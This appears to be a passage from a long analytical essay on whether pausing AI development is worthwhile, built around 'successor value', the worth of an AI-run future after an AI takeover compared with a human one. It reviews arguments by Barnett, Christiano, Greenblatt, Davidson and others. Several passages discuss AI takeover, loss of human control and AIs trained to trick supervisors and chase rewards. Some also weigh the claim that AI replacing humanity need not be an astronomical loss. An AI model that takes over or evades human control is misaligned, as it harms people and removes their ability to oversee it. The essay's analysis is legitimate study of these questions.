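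A short calculation posted on the forum LessWrong, *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, estimates the value of a pause, which none of these models does. It gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of going right if it arrives by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance if it is delayed until 2100. It values a good outcome at 10²⁶ dollars, reduced by 1 per cent in total if it comes after the 66-year delay, and a bad one at −10¹⁸ dollars. The expected value of waiting is then about 1.4 times that of not waiting.

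The author did not think any reasonable choice of numbers would change the conclusion, but the numbers used make *s* practically zero, because −10¹⁸ is only a hundred-millionth the size of 10²⁶. If we raise *s* and change nothing else, waiting stops being worthwhile once *s* passes about 0.95. Even with a 20-percentage-point reduction in risk, the threshold is that low because losing 1 per cent in 66 years implies a future of just 6,600 years.

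A reader commenting on *Pausing AI is positive expected value* argued that even an AI that cared only about something like paperclips might have a little value, and that filling the universe with a little value would add up to a lot. The author replied that this was the crux of their disagreement, and that someone who thought the outcome good could indeed use the formula to justify rushing.

Other recent work on timing leaves out successor value. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people who exist now, and sets aside digital minds with moral status as an "arcane" matter, along with aliens and theology. In a note posted with the paper, he wrote that he had also meant to analyse the impersonal view, which counts future lives too, but that this "might never get done". His earlier calculations of astronomical waste therefore still have no counterpart for the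 value of an AI civilisation.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI lab that divides its computing power between customers, research on new capabilities and safety research. At full speed, the risk of an irreversible loss of human control is 75 per cent, a figure Gan takes from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. In one plan, the lab starts with safety research and then follows its original development path up to a year late. Its computing power has grown by then, so it can keep to that path with a smaller share and use the rest for safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the risk falls to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.

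Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately without converting one into the other, so readers can supply their own *s*. A reduction of 67 percentage points in the risk is large enough that, even if only the next hundred years counted, a year's delay would be worthwhile for anyone who put *s* below about 0.98. For someone who put *s* at 1, the same reduction would have no long-run value to offset the lost services. The argument is weakest on the size of the reduction, which depends on how productive safety research is. Gan points out that nobody has measured this.

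### What the small model leaves out

The model measures long-run value and has no separate term for harm to living people. In the row where *s* is 1, no delay is justified to prevent a takeover, even one that would kill eight billion people. Those deaths are a tiny part of the sum compared with the value of a supercluster. Most people would think killing everyone alive is wrong regardless of what came next, but they would have to add that objection separately.

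It also assumes that a pause changes only the chance of takeover. But a pause might also affect what kind of AI takes over, which could change *s*, or how good a human-directed future would be. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* points out that the expected value of a future without takeover may depend on how soon advanced AI arrives, with factors pulling in both directions. If a pause made that future 1 per cent better, the gain would be almost as large as that from cutting the risk of a worthless takeover by one percentage point, and it would count even for someone who valued AI successors as highly as humans. If the pause let a worse government take the lead, the loss could be just as large.

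Finally, each row of the first table assumes that *s* is known. Someone who thinks *s* could be −1 or 2 can't find their answer in either row, and the two rows lead to opposite recommendations.

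## The argument that AI replacement is not an astronomical loss

Bostrom's arithmetic supports very long delays to prevent an AI takeover only if an AI-run future would be worth less than a human one. Matthew Barnett argues that people who use the arithmetic to defend a pause rarely show that it would be. He made this argument in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (April 2024) and has returned to it since. He uses "unaligned" to mean AIs that do not share human preferences.

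### The asteroid and the AI

In 2025 Barnett set out what he took to be the standard case for delaying AI among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The case starts with Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk even a tiny amount is worth more than reaching a good future slightly sooner. It then adds that AI might wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it, and that delay would make this less likely by giving researchers and regulators more time. Delay therefore seems justified almost no matter how much it harms people alive today.

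Barnett thinks this moves too quickly from human extinction to the loss of everything. His own argument has five steps:

1. Bostrom's reasoning puts enormous weight on preventing a catastrophe because the catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future.
2. A large enough asteroid would do that. It would kill everyone and leave nobody to build a later civilisation.
3. An AI that destroyed humanity would still exist afterwards. It would probably build a civilisation of its own, which could spread through the universe.
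4. A utilitarian counts the well-being or satisfied preferences of whoever exists, and has no reason to prefer humans as such.
5. Losing humanity to AI is therefore not automatically an astronomical loss. Anyone who says it is needs to show that the AI civilisation would be worth much less than ours.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls such a takeover a "catastrophe of replacement". He thinks it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but a "localized, short-term" one. If he is right, the number of people a pause might save is not vastly larger than the number who might die because it delays medicine, so we have to estimate both.

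Barnett describes Bostrom's argument as specifically about risks that would permanently eliminate all intelligent life. This is too narrow, because an AI civilisation that did nothing worthwhile with the stars would also be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Whether the argument covers an AI takeover therefore depends on what the AIs would do afterwards, and the asteroid comparison does not show that takeovers fall outside it.

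### What Barnett concedes

Barnett does not say that it would be acceptable for everyone to die, and he accepts that a utilitarian could have good reasons for delay. For example, AIs might have no experiences or might cause immense suffering, or humans might be more likely than AIs to pursue utilitarian goals. But he complains that people seldom argue for these claims or offer evidence. Without these claims, he thinks, the case for delay depends on an unstated wish to keep the human species going.

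Some people had given reasons unrelated to species for thinking that AI successors would have little value. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* itself quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thought it as realistic to compare AIs to corporations as to children, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space. A reader of Barnett's 2025 argument pointed to another AI safety researcher, Nate Soares, who expected an AI takeover to leave a universe with little or no conscious experience.

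Barnett has less evidence about people's motives, relying on conversations with effective altruists and his own reading of articles and social media posts. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* he also offered a different explanation, based on a poll he ran on Twitter: many effective altruists expect little value from unaligned AI because they picture a machine that wants only to make paperclips. They may be wrong about what AIs will want, but that is not a bias towards their own species, since they would presumably be just as unhappy about a human who wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips.

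### Three moral views

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* compares three views about what matters most. A total utilitarian who takes the long view cares most about eventually filling the universe with large numbers of happy beings. A species preservationist cares most about the survival of the human species, over and above the lives of the individuals in it. A near-termist cares most about the well-being of people who are alive now or soon will be. Barnett's verdicts are as follows.

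| Moral view | Value of alignment work | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism with a long view | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, and plausibly neutral if the delay is for the sake of alignment |
| Species preservationism | Clearly good in nearly every case | Clearly good if AI puts the survival of the species at more than a negligible risk |
| Near-termism | Clearly good in nearly every case | Probably harmful if the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, is below one in three |

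Barnett finds the first and third views the most convincing. He rejects species preservationism, the only one of the three he thinks clearly supports a long delay. He still supports useful alignment work, mainly because it would benefit people alive now.

The last entry in the table depends on the size of the risk, but a pause should be judged by how much it reduces that risk. A two-in-three chance of extinction would be no reason to wait if waiting did not lower it. Barnett has since said that he would accept a year's delay that lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that lowered it by one.

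Barnett objects to species preservationism because its adherents could accept a hundred-year delay to a cure for ageing, and billions of early deaths, to make extinction one percentage point less likely. That trade is unattractive, but Bostrom's utilitarian would accept a delay of ten million years for the same reduction in existential risk. Both would sacrifice people alive today because they give great weight to the distant future. They disagree only about what would count as losing that future. If AIs would have lives exactly as good as ours, only the preservationist would still make the trade to keep AI from replacing us.

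Barnett acknowledges that his three views are not the only ones. Someone could count the welfare of AIs in full and still think that something would be lost if humanity ended, much as people regret the death of a language even if its last speakers had happy lives. Suppose this regret lowered the successor value from 1 to 0.9. In the earlier billion-year model, that would justify a delay of a million years for each percentage point of risk removed. A mild preference for human continuity is therefore as decisive as an absolute one when the pause would last only a few years, and it is much harder to dismiss as prejudice.

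### Whether anything would survive us

Some of the catastrophes that people fear from AI would be much more like an asteroid strike than like AIs replacing humans. In the comments on Barnett's 2026 post, Toby Tremlett pointed out that people might misuse AI to make biological weapons before AIs could keep themselves running. If everyone died, the power plants would fail and the AIs would stop working too.

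Tremlett thought such weapons were unlikely to cause extinction, but even a small chance matters here. Suppose 1% of the catastrophes that a pause would prevent would leave nothing behind, and the rest would each lead to an AI civilisation as good as ours. The average successor value would be 0.99, which is still low enough to justify a very long delay in the billion-year model. Even a convinced successionist therefore has reason to worry about AI and biological weapons, though not necessarily to want a general pause, because stopping AI systems from helping people make pathogens might remove much of the same danger without delaying anything else.

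Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, doubted that surviving AIs would build a civilisation, because they might be one enormous mind or have only brief mental states that end when they reach a particular goal. Richardson gave the second possibility a 50 per cent chance, but called this a random guess. Machines without lasting inner lives could still build factories and spacecraft, so the point bears more on the value of their expansion than on whether it would happen.

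Charlie Guthmann argued that if there are aliens, they might settle the stars in our place after an asteroid destroyed us, so that would be a catastrophe of replacement too. This weakens the astronomical argument against every kind of human extinction, including extinction by AI, so it doesn't help the case for a pause.

### Speciesism and the burden of proof

Speciesism means giving some beings' interests less weight simply because of their species. In 2025, one of Barnett's critics objected that he was using the word to shift the burden of proof, arguing that he had made a strong claim, that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one, without giving any evidence for it. Barnett replied that nobody had good evidence that it would be less valuable either.

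Barnett could point out a gap in someone else's argument without knowing anything about the worth of AIs. But to call an AI takeover a localised disaster, he has to show much more, because that implies the long-run future would be about as good without us. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he makes a positive claim: "I view unaligned AIs as having comparable moral value to humans". He bases it on physicalist views of consciousness, which explain the mind as a physical process. Even if the claim is true of each AI, it doesn't follow that their civilisation would go as well as ours. Some human societies have been far better to live in than others, although their members had equal moral worth.

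A commenter called Denkenberger similarly argued that Barnett's conclusion holds only if the two futures would be worth almost exactly the same, to within one part in a billion. Most people think a future under AI would be worse and some think it would be better, but the two are very unlikely to be equal. A takeover would therefore probably make an astronomical difference in one direction or the other. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover might only postpone the loss of human control, which would make the long-run effect of a pause small. That may be so, but it is a separate argument about how long a pause would make a difference. If we don't know which future would be better, we don't know whether a takeover would be a gain or a loss, but the difference could still be enormous.

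Another reader doubted that people wanted to save the species itself. The reader argued that many of those who worry about AI takeover expect the future to belong to emulated humans, which are human minds running on computers. These minds would have no genes, so the aim can't be to preserve a genetic line. Barnett accepted this, but said that these people still favoured a species in a broader sense that includes faithful digital copies of biologically evolved minds. He thought that an impartial utilitarian would have no reason to favour that group.

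Under that broader definition, the charge of speciesism is less convincing. People who would welcome digital humans but not other AIs may do so because they expect only digital humans to have things like friendship or a sense of humour. That is a prediction, and Barnett can reasonably ask them to support it. The charge is much more convincing if they would still object to an AI that had all of these things.

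### Whose values the future would serve

Some critics denied that we should judge the future from an impartial standpoint. One argued that humans care about more things than anyone can list, so our only "pointer" to our values is ourselves. We discover what we care about by living and thinking about it. AIs would not have the same pointer, so a universe they shaped to suit themselves would probably be worse by our standards.

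In an earlier exchange with Barnett, another critic had made a similar point with numbers. The critic imagined a million possible values, of which humanity holds a thousand, including yours, and gives them equal weight. An AI aligned with humanity would give your value a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI would pick some number *S* of the million at random and weight those equally. The chance that it picks yours is *S* in a million, and if it does, yours gets 1/*S* of the weight. Multiplying the two gives an expected weight of one in a million, whatever *S* is. Your value's expected weight is therefore a thousand times higher under the aligned AI.

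The thousandfold difference comes from assuming that the unaligned AI chooses at random. Barnett expects AIs to pick up many human moral concepts because they learn largely from human data. He also thinks that wanting to create good experiences is simple enough for many kinds of mind to arrive at. The critic was less sure and suspected that humans become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy. If AIs felt none of these, reading about them might not make them care.

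Barnett also asked whose values "our values" meant, since he, his generation and all the humans who will ever live want different things. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see whether they start to sound arbitrary. They do, and a label alone is a poor reason to want one group in charge. But many people would object to a particular government taking over the world because of what it would do with the power rather than where it came from, and a critic of AI takeover can object on the same grounds.

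Barnett is a moral anti-realist, so he doesn't think any moral view is objectively more reasonable than another, and he concedes that utilitarianism is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral standpoint. The critic who had raised the burden of proof was willing to value human civilisation over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone, and preferred to argue for AI safety from the common-sense view that human extinction would be really bad. Barnett doesn't dispute the logic of that argument, but he objects when people who hold such a view present their case as impartial utilitarianism.

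One can also give weight to the survival of the species without claiming that humans matter more than other beings. People alive now want humanity to continue, and a moral view that counts their preferences has to count that one. A reader compared the choice to a couple's decision between having a baby and getting a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot would suffer from never existing, but the couple's desire for a baby is a good enough reason to have one.

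Barnett thought that this preference was real but fairly weak, because people spend most of their money on themselves and their families and save little for distant generations. The reader replied that an individual's savings have almost no effect on whether humanity survives. The reader also thought that people, if given a vote, would refuse a significantly higher chance of human extinction in exchange for a few extra years of life. Neither cited a survey that asked the question directly. Still, savings seem a poor measure, since most people spend nothing on preventing nuclear war but presumably care a lot about avoiding it.

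### Replacement by our children

Barnett compares replacement by AIs with ordinary death. He coined the word "shumanity" for all the humans alive today. Without a major medical advance, shumanity will be gone in little more than a century, along with its particular mix of values, and other people will run the world. Barnett thinks this is very bad for those who die, but hardly anyone calls it an astronomical loss. He does not find it obvious that being replaced by AIs would be much worse.

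His critics replied that we have far more in common with our children than with AIs. Children inherit our genes and grow up in our culture, so they are likely to share many of our values even when they rebel against some. One critic added that we inherited a world from earlier generations and have obligations to the next one, so we have no right to trade away that generation's influence to AI systems. Barnett answered that AIs would not be strangers either, since people would shape them through training. He also pointed out that human values change a great deal over time. Utilitarianism, for instance, was not really part of the culture five hundred years ago.

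The comparison does show that a change in the values of those in charge isn't necessarily a catastrophe. Few people want the values of the year 1500 back. But we can't tell from it how different AIs' values would be, and although many generations of humans have replaced one another, we have never seen AIs replace us. Barnett's critics also don't have to welcome every human successor. One of them said it would be pretty bad if future people believed that glory lay only in war and that they had a duty to enslave their enemies.

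Dying of old age and dying in an AI takeover are also very different for the people concerned. Barnett wrote in 2024 that AI killing everyone would not be far worse than billions of people gradually dying of ageing over several decades. But a thirty-year-old who dies of old age lives another forty or fifty years first, and a small child lives almost a whole life.

Barnett has made a similar comparison with past mass extinctions, which did not end complex life. Vasco Grilo, who broadly agreed with Barnett, asked whether the dinosaurs would have thought their extinction bad, even though it may have helped mammals and eventually humans to emerge. But the mammals that took over had nervous systems and could feel pain and pleasure, and whether AI can feel either is one of the main things in doubt about it.

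### A good century or two terrible years

One of Barnett's critics appealed to the common-sense view that human extinction would be terrible. Barnett responded with a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia. They then die peacefully, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the second, everyone has two years of brutal misery and a painful death, and an entirely different set of humans replaces them. Humanity goes extinct only in the first future, but Barnett suspected that most people would prefer it.

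He is probably right, although he guessed without asking anyone. If so, most people do not put the survival of the species above everything else. This is a fair objection to the extreme form of species preservationism, which would have to choose the two terrible years.

The argument is much weaker against anyone who cares about both the species and the people in it. Someone could care a great deal about human survival and still be unwilling to give up the first future, which has fifty times as many years, all of them wonderful, and a painless end. The new humans in the second future also arrive after everyone else has died, so nobody's children or grandchildren are among them.

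A better test would keep the hundred good years the same and change only who comes afterwards. Most people would surely choose their own descendants over the aliens. We could then measure how much the survival of humanity matters to them by asking how many of the good years they would give up for it.

Barnett himself said that the example does not apply directly to AI. A pause would not mean two years of misery, since life would go on much as it does now, with the same diseases and the same progress in other fields. Racing ahead would also not guarantee everyone a century in a utopia before AI took over. The example also stipulates that the aliens are sentient, and we would not have that assurance about AI successors.

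### How much depends on replacement

A commenter called Larks asked Barnett how much his conclusion depended on the view that replacing humanity would not be bad in the long run. Barnett has several other reasons for favouring acceleration, which even someone who thought an AI civilisation would be worthless could accept. He thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would not meaningfully lower the risk. In his view, technologies such as aircraft and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that came up. He also expects society to regulate AI too heavily, so he is reluctant to push for more regulation.

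But those reasons are not enough to answer Bostrom. A two-year pause could reduce risk by far too little for Barnett to call the reduction meaningful, and the reduction could still be thousands of times larger than Bostrom's arithmetic requires to justify the pause. Unless a pause would do no good at all, or would add to the risk in some other way, Barnett needs a reason to leave the astronomical numbers out of the calculation. The replacement argument would provide one if AI successors were worth as much as we are. Otherwise he has to rely on his more general view that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years.

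## What an AI-run future might be worth

Barnett's replacement argument works only if the successor value, *s*, is very close to 1. That number depends on whether the AIs can be benefited or harmed, whether their lives go well if so, and what they do with the resources they control.

If AIs can be benefited or harmed, they are moral patients, meaning their welfare counts for its own sake. Being a moral patient is different from being a good successor. A mouse is probably a moral patient, but it would make a poor successor. An AI that felt nothing could be an excellent successor if it spent the next billion years giving other beings wonderful lives.

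Paul Christiano drew this distinction in a 2018 post about which AIs we should be happy to hand the universe to. He worried that people who argued for caring about AI welfare would slip into arguing that we should welcome whatever AIs chose to do. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) also separate the danger of creating unaligned AIs that threaten humanity from the danger of mistreating AIs that deserve moral consideration, and argue that avoiding both at once would be extremely hard. Someone could therefore campaign for AI rights and still put *s* near zero.

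Christiano thought an AI's preferences mattered far more to the long-run future than its experiences. The AI that takes over may be a tiny fraction of all the minds that ever exist, but its preferences would shape what it builds everywhere.

### Christiano's test for a good successor

Christiano called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of building an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor needs an *s* above 0.9. He was asking mainly about the rest of the universe and set aside what would happen to people on Earth. An aligned AI passes easily, because handing it control doesn't really give any control away. He wanted to know which unaligned AIs would also pass.

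Any value of *s* corresponds to a gamble like this. Someone who puts *s* at 0.7 should accept up to a 30 per cent risk of extinction to get an aligned AI instead of the successor, and someone who puts it at 0.25 should accept up to 75 per cent.

The test assumes that extinction would leave the universe empty, which may be wrong. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he gives aliens around a 50 per cent chance of settling our part of the universe. Together, these estimates give about a 75 per cent chance that somebody would take our place. If those civilisations were as good as ours on average, extinction would be worth 0.75 instead of 0. Christiano's gamble would then be worth 0.975, and an AI would need an *s* above that to pass.

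MacAskill notes that an AI that took over would probably also keep aliens from using the stars. If the AI did nothing worthwhile with the stars itself, its takeover would be a greater loss than an asteroid that killed everyone, because the asteroid would leave the stars available to aliens. One reader of Christiano's post made the same point about nuclear war.

Christiano guessed that letting unaligned AIs flourish on their own terms would recover about 25 per cent of the value that we would lose by failing to build an aligned one. He said that more thought could lower this to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. The 25 per cent is an average over the unaligned AIs that people might build. It could mean that each would be a quarter as good as an aligned AI, or that one in four would be just as good and the rest worthless. In the second case, finding out which ones are good would be enormously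 useful. Christiano thought this was probably the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

### A civilisation in a simulation

To show that some unaligned AIs would pass his test, Christiano described a way of making one that he admitted was hopelessly impractical:

1. Simulate the Earth, and keep restarting until evolution produces a civilisation.
2. When the simulated people are slightly less advanced than we are, show them the real world.
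3. Give them control of it.

They would be AIs in the sense that they ran on our computers, and nobody would have aligned them with us. But they would have come about in much the same way as we did. Christiano appealed to the golden rule, since in their position we would want to be let out. If every civilisation let such beings out, each would give up its own world and get another inside somebody else's simulation. He thought this swap would be much better for everyone than a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

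Ruthless civilisations could cheat by keeping their own world and taking another. Christiano proposed testing the simulated people first and freeing only those who would do the same for others. If one civilisation in ten was willing, the search would take about ten times as much computing. He added that we might be inside such a test ourselves, which would give even a selfish person some reason to be generous.

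One reader thought that predicting how an alien society would behave could be as hard as aligning an AI. Another argued that a civilisation we would be glad to free must already share our values in the ways that matter, so Christiano had found a strange route to alignment rather than an alternative to it. They disagree partly over the word "aligned". Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, and a decent alien civilisation would not fit that definition because it would have its own plans.

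The example shows that a good successor needn't be human or obey humans. But the golden rule is most convincing when we could just as easily have been in the other side's position. The example is therefore much weaker evidence about the AIs that companies actually build, because these don't evolve in anything like the way we did.

Christiano therefore objected to the common intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do. He compared AIs to PepsiCo to counter the picture of them as our children, though he considered neither comparison accurate. He also warned that companies could design AIs to seem sympathetic, so an AI as single-minded as a corporation might seem more human than we do, and anyone who doubted its worth would look like a monster.

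### Whether the AIs would feel anything

Barnett expects sophisticated AIs to be conscious, whether or not they share human preferences. He points out that octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Consciousness may therefore have evolved at least twice, which would be surprising if it were a rare accident. He also notes that leading theories describe consciousness in terms of how a mind handles information. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes its contents available to many processes at once, which a computer could also do.

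The octopus gives Barnett's argument some support, but it is still an animal with neurons and a body to protect. The argument is strongest for AIs that learn in complicated physical surroundings under similar pressures, and weaker for a system that has only designed chips.

A reader of Barnett's 2024 post explained why many people would consider the octopus irrelevant. They see intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal, and joy or curiosity as separate traits that humans happen to have. On this view, a machine could be far better than us at reaching goals and have no inner life. The reader doubted this view, but someone who accepts it could agree with everything Barnett says about animals and still expect AIs to feel nothing.

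If there is a 70 per cent chance that unaligned AIs would be conscious, while humans certainly are, then *s* seems to be at most 0.7. Barnett replied that AIs might be more conscious than humans, or might care more about creating happy beings, and that either could offset the chance that they would not be conscious.

Another reason 0.7 may be too low is that, if no computer can ever be conscious, a human-directed future would also lose all the digital lives in Bostrom's larger estimate. General doubt about machine consciousness therefore reduces the expected value of both futures by a similar proportion and hardly changes *s*, which compares them. The possibility that conscious computers can exist, and that humans would build them but the AIs would not, does lower *s*.

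That possibility is quite realistic. People know what experience is like and mostly care about it, so they would have a strong reason to check for it before moving civilisation onto computers. An AI without experiences might have no such reason. The cancellation also works only for someone who counts the vast digital populations. For someone who counts only the next few centuries of biological humans on our side, doubt about machine consciousness lowers *s* by its full amount.

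### Value on purpose or as a by-product

Even if AIs are conscious, the total value of their civilisation depends on how many minds they create and what those minds are like. Barnett does not expect humans to be especially good at creating many happy minds. Few people are utilitarians, and most don't strongly want to fill the universe with happy beings. When humans create large numbers of conscious creatures, they often do so for food. Many people would also rather keep nature wild than build data centres that could hold millions of digital minds. He expects people who control aligned AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families.

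Barnett thinks that reaching a goal could feel good to an AI even if the goal might seem arbitrary. He compares an AI's wish for a paperclip with a person's wish for a luxury watch. Neither object matters much in itself, but a conscious being might be pleased to get it.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, replied to Barnett in the comments that he expected nearly all the value in the future to come from people deliberately trying to create it, and very little as a side effect of economic activity. A computer running the best life anyone knows how to design might produce far more value than one running a factory, even if the factory's software feels something.

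As an invented example, suppose that computing power devoted to creating good lives produces 100 times as much value as the same amount used for anything else. If AIs devoted none of their computing power to good lives and humans devoted a tenth of theirs, *s* would be about 0.09. If humans devoted one per cent, *s* would be about 0.5, and if they devoted a thousandth, about 0.91. So even if Barnett is right that most people are not utilitarians, the AI-run future could still be worth much less, because a small minority of humans might devote their computing power to creating good lives.

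Greenblatt gave a reason why the minority might control a lot of computing power. Suppose people who hold 10 per cent of the world's wealth want to do as much good as possible, while everyone else competes for status. Status seekers may want things like a rare piece of land on Earth or an especially beautiful star, and most of these need little computing. The people trying to do good could then buy computing power cheaply from status seekers who don't much want it. This assumes that trade works well and that computing power does not itself become a status symbol.

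Barnett answered that a utilitarian has no reason to value an intensely good experience less because an AI gives it to itself rather than to somebody else. He also suggested that a small number of very rich humans might produce less total welfare than a much larger population of poorer AIs. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings have little reason to create others, so their numbers might stay small. There are only about ten billion humans, a tiny fraction of the population the stars could support. He also doubted that AIs trained with current methods would care about their own experiences at all, and expected them to want particular outcomes in the world instead.

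Christiano made a similar point in 2018. If an AI wanted some object to exist and that object turned out to be conscious, he would still not expect much value, because nobody would be designing the object to have a good life.

This seems the best argument for a low *s* that does not rely on AIs being unconscious. It leaves open whether some AIs would also be altruists, which they might be if, as Barnett expects, they pick up human moral ideas from their training data. In the example above, if AIs devoted a fifth of their computing power to good lives while humans devoted a tenth, *s* would be about 1.9. Greenblatt expected thoughtful humans to end up with values closer to his own than AIs would, but acknowledged that he had not set out his full case. He also thought that even if two groups were both trying to create good experiences, one might achieve less than a hundredth as much per unit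 of computing, by the other's standards.

### Why the value could be negative

If AIs can be happy, they can presumably also suffer, so the considerations that raise *s* above zero could also push it below. A commenter on Christiano's post quoted a paper they had co-written on this danger. Pain is widespread among animals, which suggests it may be an efficient way to control behaviour. A superintelligence that built large numbers of simpler AIs to work for it might give them something like pain for the same reason. Humans evolved to feel empathy because they had to live with one another, but a single AI in control of everything might have no such need.

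If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI could create huge numbers of suffering minds without intending to. Suffering would probably be much rarer if it requires a detailed model of oneself. Another reader suspected that highly intelligent minds would not need pain to learn from their mistakes, but might still find fear and stress useful. That reader also expected AIs to spend far more time producing things than enjoying them, so their working conditions could matter more than their pleasures.

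If suffering counts for more than happiness, a fairly small amount of it could make the whole future bad. MacAskill estimates that, given uncertainty about ethics, suffering should get roughly four to ten times as much weight as happiness. With those weights, and if happiness and suffering were equally intense, an AI civilisation would be worse than nothing once suffering made up between 9 and 20 per cent of its experience. He also expects missed opportunities for happiness to be more common than outright suffering.

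Human control would not remove this danger. The paper the commenter quoted also described a superintelligence that cared only about humans and ignored suffering in all other minds. If people treated digital workers as badly as they now treat factory-farmed animals, the future could be terrible without any AI takeover. If the human-directed future were worse than nothing, *s* would no longer make sense as a fraction of it, and we would have to compare the two futures directly.

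### Why it could be more than 1

The value of *s* can exceed 1 only if a human-directed future would fall short of what is possible. MacAskill thinks it would achieve less than a tenth of the best feasible value. An AI civilisation that came close to the best would then be worth around ten times as much or more. He and his co-author Fin Moorhouse accept that a society run by AIs could come that close if the AIs arrived at the right moral view and acted on it. But they think few possible futures are this good, so AIs are unlikely to reach one by luck.

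If Barnett is right that humans would waste most of their opportunities, that may be a better reason to design a good successor than to accept whichever one comes along. Greenblatt wrote that, if he shared Barnett's expectations, he would be very excited about persuading humanity to hand most of its resources to an AI with broadly reasonable moral views. A pause could provide the time such a campaign would probably need.

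A second way to get a high *s* is to compare AI with the worst humans instead of humanity as a whole. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if one person or a small group used AI to seize control. Davidson points out that current AI models are more patient and honest than most people. Evolution often rewarded selfishness in humans, while developers can try to reward AIs only for good behaviour.

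However, the AIs that take over might be much worse than the average AI, because a takeover suggests their training went wrong. Davidson thinks this should lower our opinion of their values only moderately. A takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make an AI accept human control, and the AI might still have many of the good values they gave it. A human who seized power would also be unusual, and probably more narcissistic or ruthless than most. Humans may also torture their enemies out of revenge or sadism, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to do.

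Davidson expected future AIs to spend much more of their training on automated tasks such as writing software. They could come to value tidy code, or dislike running out of time on a task. He thought pursuing such goals would waste much of the universe, but still expected these AIs to create a great deal of value by human standards. He leaned towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

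A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Even if Davidson is right, his conclusion is of little use for estimating *s*, because most human-directed futures would not be dictatorships. If a dictator's future were worth 0.1 and an AI's were worth 0.2, AI takeover would be twice as good as human takeover but would still destroy four-fifths of the value. The comparison matters more if a pause would make a human dictatorship more likely.

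### What people have estimated

Very few people have published a number for *s*, and those who have often mean different things by it.

John David Pressman's *Varieties of Doom* gives one of the highest estimates of what an AI-run future might be worth. It distinguishes an AI that turns everything into meaningless objects from a successor species that resembles us in temperament. Pressman imagines a successor that learns actively, starts from a model trained on human culture and has humanlike rewards. He thinks a universe settled by this successor would be worth about 70 per cent as much as one settled by humans, but he calls deliberately causing humanity's death an atrocity.

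Pressman uses this figure to compare two choices. Developing AI carries a 10 per cent chance that such a successor kills everyone. A 30-year pause carries a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear war that leaves humanity permanently without industry. On his numbers, developing AI is worth 0.97 of a successful human future and the pause about 0.85. He thinks it obvious that a consequentialist should develop AI.

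But the AI option would be better even if the successor were worthless, since it would still be worth 0.9. The result depends mainly on the assumption that a pause is more likely to end in disaster than AI is. The 70 per cent would matter if the risk of nuclear war were lower. The pause is better when that risk is under 10 per cent if *s* is zero, but only when it is under 3 per cent if *s* is 0.7. The comparison also assumes that building AI would quickly end the danger of nuclear war, and that AI would be safe after the pause.

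In an earlier online exchange, one participant gave lower figures, estimating that AIs that took over would achieve 10 to 30 per cent of the value of human control, while aliens would achieve 50 to 90 per cent. This participant reasoned that aliens would have evolved in a situation somewhat like ours, whereas AIs that took over would probably be ones whose training had gone badly. They might, for instance, have learned to trick their supervisors and chase rewards ruthlessly. The other participant found it bizarre to trust aliens more, since AIs at least learn from human data.

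That second participant still valued an unaligned AI built tomorrow at only 15 per cent of an aligned one. They valued an unaligned AI built in a hundred years at 25 per cent and an aligned one built then at 50 per cent, both relative to an aligned AI built tomorrow. Over the century, *s* would therefore rise from 0.15 to 0.5, mainly because the aligned future would lose half its value. The participant explained that much of what they cared about was people alive now, most of whom would be dead by then. Their figures therefore reflect both the worth of AI successors and a person-affecting reason for speed.

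| Source | Estimate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | About 0.25, but possibly 0 or over 0.9 | An aligned AI |
| First participant in the exchange | 0.1 to 0.3 | Human control |
| Second participant in the exchange | 0.15 now, 0.5 in a century | An aligned AI built at the same time |
| *Varieties of Doom* | 0.7, for a humanlike successor | Humans settling the universe |
| MacAskill | Roughly 0 | The best feasible future |
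| Forethought | No number, but probably better | A human who seizes power |

MacAskill's zero uses a much stricter standard than the other figures. He agrees with Barnett that anyone who calls AI takeover bad in the long run must judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human-controlled one. He suspects most readers would make that judgement, but doubts they can justify it if they refuse to say whether American or Chinese dominance would be better for the distant future. Human-controlled futures may differ enormously.

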